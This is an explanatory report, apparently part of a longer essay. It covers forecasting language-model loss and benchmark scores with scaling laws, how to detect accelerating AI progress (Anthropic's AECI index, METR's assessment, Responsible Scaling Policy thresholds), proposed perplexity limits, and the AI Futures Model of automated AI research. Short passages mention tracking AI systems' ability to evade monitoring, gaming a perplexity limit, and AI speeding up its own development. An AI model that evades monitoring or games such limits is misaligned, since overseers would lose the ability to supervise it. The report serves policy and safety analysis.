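The difference between the original and corrected constants matters more for forecasts of the loss itself. The original unrounded constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92, while the corrected ones give 1.97. The gap grows with scale. For a system with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the two predictions are 1.79 and 1.88. Most of the gap comes from E, the irreducible loss, which is estimated from runs whose losses are still well above it. Even the corrected constants are individually uncertain. B, for example, is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

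### How close forecasts of loss have come

OpenAI made the most famous forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used a simpler equation with compute as the only input:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI fitted the scaling law's three constants to systems trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using partial results, it predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

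More recently, the Marin team trained Delphi, an openly available series of systems that follow one training recipe at increasing compute budgets. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance. That run used 10²³ operations, 300 times the compute of the runs used to make the forecast, and its final loss was within 0.2 percent of the prediction.

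The fitting method greatly affects how accurately a scaling law predicts. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on seven Delphi runs kept out of the fit. The Marin team's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla equation missed by 0.149, several times the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. A machine-learning method trained to correct the Chinchilla equation's errors missed by 0.009.

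Leaving out E can make the predicted loss much too low. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), an equation without it underpredicted the loss of a 12-billion-parameter system by half a nat, because the curve kept falling when the real losses were levelling off. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, two better-specified equations fitted to systems of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of larger ones with average errors of 1.3 and 0.8 percent. Errors also grow with distance from the fitted range. On one large collection of runs in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla equation's error was about 0.8 percent within that range and 2.5 percent far outside it. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid of sizes and data amounts, the error far outside reached 9.8 percent.

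Some error is unavoidable, because training the same system from different random starting values can change the loss by up to 4 percent, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024). A stable training recipe presumably keeps the variation well below that, but Marin had only one run at 10²³ operations, so its 0.2 percent error may be partly luck.

### Why test scores are harder to predict

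OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It found that the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged across problems, followed a power law in compute. The fit used systems with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered the predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one it shows in a graph. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

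The 15 excluded problems show a limit of the method. If small systems almost never solve a problem, OpenAI can't estimate their pass rates and has no trend to extend to a larger system. Yet a forecast of new abilities would be most useful for the problems that small systems can't solve.

Steady improvement looks sudden when a task counts as a success only if every step is right. Suppose a task has ten steps. A system with a 50 percent chance of getting each step right completes the task 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent per step, 60 percent of the time. In the Delphi series, scores on hard tests stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even though the probabilities the systems give to correct answers improve smoothly.

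Scoring rules can also hide progress. On a multiple-choice question, the score depends on whether the right option gets more probability than each wrong one. If training raises the probability of the right option from 20 to 30 percent but raises that of a wrong option from 15 to 35 percent, the system gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer more probability than before. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this probability on wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Forecasting these scores therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

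A trend may reverse. Larger systems had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, and extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did well when OpenAI tested it on the task.

### How often do test scores follow a trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined another team's results on 46 tasks to see whether performance rose in a straight line after they transformed the loss. It did on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, was too noisy to use, or showed no trend.

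The experimental setting mattered too. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used more answer choices. The text used to measure loss could also reverse the apparent ranking of two training datasets. One dataset seemed to produce better results on a conversation task for the same loss when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but the other seemed better when it was measured on computer code.

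Apple researchers got much better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute, without going through the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the equation

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose Q is 40 percent at 10²¹ operations and α is 0.2 (both invented). The left side is then 0.916. Ten times as much compute multiplies it by 0.63, giving 0.578, or an accuracy of 56 percent. The equation can't give more than 100 percent, and it produces the S-shaped curve that real scores often follow.

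One scaling law, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, predicted the benchmark scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their systems in a consistent way, held tokens per parameter fixed for this test, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They also allowed a curve that bends, while Lourie and colleagues counted an S-shaped jump as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate. Scaling laws therefore predict more reliably for a developer with a controlled series of runs and a test that its small systems can partly pass than for an outsider with a mixed collection of published results, whose success rate will be closer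 to the 39 percent that Lourie and colleagues found.

Forecasters can also use a neural network instead of a fixed equation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one, trained on the records of public systems, that predicts a system's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves. Because it needs part of the run's own history, it helps most once training is under way.

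### Observational scaling laws

Few researchers can afford a series of training runs, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fits a law to about 100 public systems instead. A single curve from compute to test scores fits badly, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. The paper therefore splits the curve into two steps. Each family of systems has its own efficiency at turning compute into a few capabilities, which are inferred from standard benchmarks. Those capabilities then determine how well a system does on other tasks, and the law assumes that this second step is the same for all families.

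Several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly then followed smooth S-shaped curves, which could be estimated from smaller systems. The law also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from its results on simpler tests. That prediction needed GPT-4's own scores, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 was trained. Forecasting an untrained system requires first predicting its capability from its family's efficiency, and a new family has no earlier systems from which to estimate that efficiency.

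Marin combines the two methods by using its own runs to predict how much probability a large system will give to correct answers, then using outside systems to convert that probability into accuracy. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares direct forecasts with ones that go through an intermediate capability score.

### Forecasting from scores near zero

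A 2026 method gets a usable trend from systems that fail a test almost completely. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by degrees. They show the system part of a worked solution, or let a stronger system influence its choice of words, and measure accuracy at each level of help. More help has much the same effect as more scale. They can therefore fit one equation to both:

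accuracy ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute or size, H is the level of help, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index. The full version also has a floor and a ceiling. Small systems with help show how steep the curve is. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a larger system working alone.

The largest Delphi system scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. The hinted law, fitted only to systems with at most a thousandth of its compute, predicted that score to within 3 points. A standard law fitted to the same systems was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included systems with a tenth of the compute. Across several families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the worst case, a standard curve through two small Qwen2.5 systems predicted nearly 100 percent for a system that scored 12 percent, while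 the prediction with hints was off by 3 points.

The method requires a correct worked solution to every problem, and these are hard to get for tests at the limit of human ability. It is also sensitive to noise. On Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several runs at most compute budgets, and 10.2 when they used only the original run at each. Delphi was the only one of their five model families that its developers had built as a controlled series, so it is unclear how much of the error on the other four comes from the method.

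### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Kaplan's objection to limits based on loss applies to forecasts too: loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate R during this stage as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time, when progress is less regular.

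The ceiling is hard to estimate early. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, so the fit alone gives little reason to prefer either. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute, far less than the factor of 300 for Delphi's loss. Forecasts varied more in coding and planning.

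Developers also make different choices after pretraining, so two teams with the same compute budget can end up with very different systems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* therefore forecasts the best performance that developers reliably reach at each budget, which it estimates from thousands of public systems. For most tasks, this limit follows an S-shaped curve that has stayed stable over time, but the curve for mathematical reasoning has changed. A developer can use such a curve to see what a budget makes possible, though its own system may fall well short.

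## How does one measure show whether AI progress has sped up?

A fitted trend gives good forecasts only while its slope stays the same. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, capability scores should climb faster. Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to such an acceleration. Researchers therefore need a way to tell a lasting acceleration from a few unusually good systems.

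### A line with one break

Ho and colleagues focus on frontier systems, those with the highest capability of any system at the time they came out. They fit a line whose slope can change once, which in symbols is

C(t) = a + b₁·t + (b₂ − b₁)·max(0, t − τ)

C(t) is the capability of the frontier at time t, τ is the date of the break, and b₁ and b₂ are the slopes before and after it. The last term is zero until the break and then grows with time. The fitting routine estimates the date as well as the slopes. Ho and colleagues count the change as an acceleration if b₂/b₁ exceeds a threshold, which they set at 2.

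A change of slope is hard to see at first. Suppose capability rises by 0.4 units a year and then speeds up to 0.8. Three months after the change, the frontier is only 0.1 units above the old trend. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best systems were within about 0.2 units of one another, so ordinary differences between systems could easily hide a 0.1-unit gap, or create one when progress hasn't sped up.

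To find out how often the method is right, the researchers tested it on artificial histories with known answers. In these histories, benchmarks became steadily harder, capabilities began improving faster at a chosen date, and random noise was added to the scores. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all systems had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all systems accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

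Ho and colleagues also generated histories with no acceleration. The method falsely detected acceleration in 38 percent of them on average, ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record.

On real data, the fit put a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which is just short of the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* similarly finds a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, as well as a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The two measures share few tests, so a false alarm is less likely when both speed up in the same year, though the estimated dates are six months apart. The first reasoning systems, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, appeared between those dates. They are a plausible cause, but the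 dates are too imprecise to confirm it.

### What a 38 percent false-alarm rate means for a decision

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the method detects 90 percent of real doublings (both figures are invented). In 100 such situations, the method would raise 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. An alarm would raise the chance of a real doubling from 20 percent to only 37 percent, while no alarm would lower it to about 4 percent. With these figures, the regulator learns more when there is no alarm than when there is one.

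Whether a 37 percent chance of a real acceleration justifies a pause in development depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Pausing does less expected harm if missing a real acceleration is more than 1.7 times as bad as pausing needlessly. Many people would accept that ratio, but a rule of pausing at every alarm would soon lose support, since most of the pauses would be unnecessary. A company that repeats the test after each release also gets more chances of a false alarm. Ho and colleagues call their method fairly ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, alongside other evidence. A high rate of false alarms matters less for that purpose, because an investigation is far less disruptive than a pause.

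### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI. According to an online reference page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and applies it to about 300 systems, mostly from public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable with a public index score.

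In April 2026 Anthropic used AECI to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken the trend, and the measured speedup depended heavily on where it placed the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.28) with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a single strong system could produce the steeper slope. Claude Opus 4.7, announced within nine days of Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, although it is a smaller class of system.

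### METR's assessment

METR had more data and much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, all relative to the pace before October 2025.

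| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's systems | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Systems from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 |

METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the statistical interval around 1.9 because it also accounts for doubts about the index itself. For example, Anthropic's systems now get nearly everything right on many of the index's benchmarks, and METR is unsure how far results on well-specified tasks carry over to other work.

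The scores also fit a one-time jump combined with a smaller change in slope. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched it quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because only a steeper slope keeps widening the gap over the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public systems alone could support a jump with no change of pace. He argues that the unreleased systems in METR's chart rule this out, and notes that the latest additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Both fits imply that progress has sped up, but dprkay's implies slower future progress than a break in slope alone.

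### The threshold at stake

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to more compute or other inputs.

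The index doesn't show whether Anthropic has met the first condition, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. In the public version of an August document, the company said the effect of AI on its research was "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the systems Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those systems might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold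 for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

The measure is so imprecise that a company near the threshold can defend saying either that it has crossed it or that it hasn't. A policy could avoid this problem by specifying in advance which estimate counts and how much uncertainty to allow. If the policy took effect once the upper end of the interval passed 2, for example, the published AECI estimate would already have triggered it.

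### Is AI the cause?

A fitted break shows that scores rose faster but doesn't identify the reason. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If progress is running at twice its old rate and the 80 percent refers to the extra speed, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

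The public can't check this part of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and to avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Anyone can refit a line to the published AECI scores, as dprkay did, but the 80 percent depends on METR's judgement of unpublished evidence.

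*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers a rival explanation. The 2024 acceleration on Epoch AI's index came almost entirely from OpenAI, while Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, and nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which OpenAI got a year earlier.

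Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, one of the systems that make the slope since October 2025 so steep, gives this explanation some support. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR's view could still be right, because its 80 percent refers to the acceleration as it stands now, and AI may now be sustaining a speedup that people started. Later data should help to separate the two explanations. A change in training methods would leave a steeper but steady slope. If AI is speeding up the research, and better systems speed it up more, the slope should keep getting steeper unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

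One can also start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work, and ask whether it is large enough to double overall progress. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods, so doubling progress through methods alone requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, the required uplift is the square of this factor, or 4 to 9. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, she settles on about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

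That agreement is weaker than it looks. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In April, Anthropic also estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times the 4 that its staff then reported. An uplift of 12 would fall well short of that estimate. Whether the survey result supports METR's attribution or counts against it therefore depends on the equation that links researchers' output to progress.

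### Why company and independent indices can disagree

When METR included systems from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its systems to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

A company that is catching up will also show a steeper slope than the field. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year, and a company that has kept pace from 10 points behind closes the gap within a year. Its scores rise by 25 points that year, 1.67 times its earlier rate, even though the frontier hasn't accelerated. Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the system represented about six months of progress in two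 on Anthropic's index. Outside analysts put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's scale. A reader pointed out in a comment that both results come from Anthropic's scores. The analysts had only converted them to compare the system with those of OpenAI and Google.

The choice of tests also affects how much progress an index shows. According to the article, Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics probably has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. If so, a system that improves mainly at coding would gain more on Anthropic's index, and coding arguably matters more for automating AI research. Outsiders can check an independent index, but it usually can't include unreleased systems, which are the first to show an acceleration inside a company. For a threshold about one company's progress, the internal index is more relevant, provided that an outside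 body can audit it.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks, so it provides a separate check. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 systems going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one break to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

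The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. If that slope were 0.032 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.9, and if it were 0.012, the ratio would be 13. The ratio also doesn't mean that capability grew seven times as fast. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's systems improved enormously through later training in the almost three years between them. He also relays doubts about the data. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and the test sample is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely. The published figures make the acceleration in pretraining hard to dismiss, but they don't measure it in any unit that bears on risk.

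### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) bases its proposed common limits partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text, and that perplexity would remain a common measure no matter how much of the research AI takes over. From recent progress, he expects further transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know which ones, at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904. Before crossing the first limit, companies would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning.

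A shared limit requires comparable numbers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's systems split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two systems each have a total loss of 90 nats on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second is inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment isn't hard. Companies would still have to use the same test text. At present each measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can look for an acceleration by comparing the slopes of the curves, but they can't compare the levels, which a common limit requires.

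### Kaplan's reply

In his reply of December 4, Kaplan grants that loss is useful for forecasting but objects that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. He supports this objection with figures for particular systems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists some of these figures.

| System | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
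| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is about 17 months of progress at the rate Anthropic measured on its own systems before Opus 4.5. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

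Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could change the number by altering the training setup or the test format, and they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises a related concern from Anthropic that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

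Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share most of these worries but still support a limit. Their extreme example of gaming is a system that never produces the letter Z, which could be highly capable yet have infinite perplexity. They expect auditors to catch anything so blatant, though subtler cases might be hard even to define. Unused methods would accumulate under a limit, and a company that broke it, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They also think existing pretrained systems may be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers. In their view, these problems make the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, because it would still gain time and companies could add further limits later. That seems right if companies treat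 the perplexity limit as a first step, but much less so if they adopt it in place of limits on reinforcement learning.

Kaplan proposes to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. He also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. A capability index covers the gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't capture, and the ability to evade monitoring directly affects whether people can still supervise a system. AI's effect on research is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic had already begun to publish how much of its research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But AI could do most of the work by volume while experiments and human decisions still determine how fast research moves, so converting that share into a rate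 of progress requires a model of how research works.

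## How does an integrated model forecast the automation of AI research?

An integrated model puts the whole research process into one set of equations. AI systems help write code, the code runs experiments, the experiments lead to better training methods, and better methods produce better AI systems. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates this loop at a leading AI company. Its main outputs are the dates of two milestones: Automated Coder (AC), when AI can replace the company's whole coding staff, and Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when AI can replace all its human researchers.

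A hypothetical company illustrates the loop. Its coding labour, compute for experiments and researchers' skill at choosing experiments all start at 1.

### From effective compute to coding labour

The model measures capability by effective compute:

E = C_train · S

C_train is training compute and S is software efficiency. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders.

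The share of coding tasks that AI can do, A, follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute:

A = M / (1 + e^(−k·ln(E/E₀)))

E₀ is the midpoint of the curve, k sets its steepness and M is its ceiling. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the ceiling is above 1 because a ceiling of exactly 1 would always leave some important tasks that humans do better, which they consider unrealistic. With M at 1.05, for example, A reaches 100 percent when (E/E₀)^k is 20, and the model caps it there.

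For each task i, the model adds up human and AI labour:

G_i = H_i + η_i·K_i

H_i is the labour of human coders on the task, K_i is the compute spent on AI coders, and η_i is the labour that each unit of that compute supplies. Until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, E_i, η_i is zero. After that it equals η_init·(E/E_i)^η_slope, so AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. The company assigns people and compute to tasks in the way that produces the most coding labour overall. That total is

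L = (∫₀¹ G_i^ρc di)^(1/ρc)

The integral runs over all coding tasks. The parameter ρc determines how far extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If ρc were 1, all tasks would be interchangeable. The default is −2, which makes them poor substitutes, so the tasks with the least labour limit the total.

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the invented company's coding tasks, and the company has enough compute that these tasks no longer limit it. It moves all its coders to the remaining tenth, where each task now gets ten times as much human labour as before. Coding labour rises by a factor of (0.1 × 10⁻²)^(−1/2), or about 32. This factor, coding labour with AI divided by coding labour without it, is the model's coding uplift. If AI could do only half of the tasks, the uplift would be about 2.8.

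In the model, an uplift of 32 makes the company's coding only 5.6 times as fast, because people and AI agents working in parallel duplicate work and wait for one another. The model accounts for this by raising L to the power λ, which is 0.5 by default.

One doubtful assumption is that the set of coding tasks stays fixed. Cheap AI labour leads companies to write more low-value code, which would raise measured output without helping research much.

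### From coding labour to experiments

Research also needs compute to run experiments. The model combines it with coding labour to get the rate of experiments, X:

X = (α·(C_x^ζ)^ρx + (1 − α)·(L^λ)^ρx)^(1/ρx)

C_x is the compute for experiments. The exponent ζ gives it diminishing returns. At the default value of 0.65, ten times as much compute counts as 4.5 times as much. The parameter α is the weight of compute relative to labour. The parameter ρ_x again measures how well compute and labour can replace each other, and its median value is −0.155.

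Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. As ρx approaches zero, it becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, which METR (2026) uses to estimate how much AI raises the output of individual researchers. In METR's version, output is the amount of code raised to the power β, times the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time researchers spend coding. If they spend half their time coding and AI quadruples their code but nothing else, their output doubles. METR describes the Cobb-Douglas function as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes for labour and compute. The two functions give similar results for moderate changes but diverge for large ones, as the table shows for an invented α of 0.6 and no change in compute.

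| Speed of coding | Rate of experiments, AI Futures Model | Rate of experiments, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 27 | Unlimited |

The invented company, where AI does 90 percent of the coding tasks, therefore runs experiments less than twice as fast as before. The ceiling of 27 follows from α, and the developers are very unsure of α's value. They give a 90 percent interval in which unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of 2 to 201.

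They set these parameters by estimating how well human researchers would do in cases such as having ten times as much compute or unlimited coding labour. But an AI much better than any human might find experiments that need less compute, or coordinate its work with less waste, so the function might be wrong at the levels of labour that matter after AC.

### Research taste

Fast experiments help only if they are worth running. Research taste is the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies taste, T, by the rate of experiments to get research effort:

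R = T · X

Taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

An AI system's taste is proportional to E^m, where E is effective compute. In the median case with Lifland's original parameters, m is 0.248, so a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's taste by 77 percent. The AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and T is the average taste of the resulting staff. T rises slowly while the AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once its taste exceeds that of most researchers. An average probably gives the best researchers too little influence, since they choose directions for many others. The developers intended to use something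 other than an average but ran out of time.

Extending the curve past the human range is a bigger assumption. An AI whose taste is nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's, and nobody has observed a researcher that good. The model does include an upper limit on taste, which slows growth at high levels.

### Closing the loop

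Research effort raises software efficiency according to an equation from the economist Charles Jones's theory of growth:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, R/S^β. The parameter β (unrelated to METR's time share) measures how much harder further improvements become. Lifland's original median case had a β of 0.315, so each doubling of software efficiency means that 24 percent more effort is needed to keep the same growth rate.

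If AI can't yet replace any of the invented company's researchers, the company's taste is still 1 and its research effort is 1.9, so software efficiency grows 1.9 times as fast at first. But the company uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and the growth rate gradually returns to what it would have been without AI. If AI gave no further help and the other inputs grew as before, software efficiency would end up between seven and eight times as high as without AI. That is a little over a year's progress at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimate.

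The AI Futures Project's previous model, built for the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, did not account for this effect. It implicitly assumed that a lasting twofold uplift in software research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. With a β of 0.315, such an uplift would instead raise software efficiency about ninefold in the long run, and growth would then return to its old rate.

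Higher software efficiency increases effective compute, which raises the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and the loop repeats. In the first version of the model, better methods improved AI systems immediately. In August 2026 the developers added a delay for the time a company needs to train a new system with those methods. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How the company reaches the milestones

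An AI qualifies as AC if, when moved into the present-day company and given 5 percent of its compute, it would do as much coding alone as the human coders would do without AI. At that point, the company would rather lose its coders than its AI. In the equations, AI reaches AC when effective compute is high enough for it to cover the full range of coding tasks.

For SAR, the AI's taste must also equal that of a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's best researcher. If the AI has the taste of a median researcher when it reaches AC, its taste must rise by a factor of 3.7, which takes about 200 times as much effective compute at an m of 0.248. How long this takes depends mostly on how much automated coding speeds up research and how quickly taste improves. The gap is smaller if the AI has good taste when it reaches AC.

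The AI Futures Model treats research taste and coding as separate skills, which lets it forecast progress past full automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats them as one skill, so it does not forecast how fast AI improves after SAR.

### When progress speeds itself up

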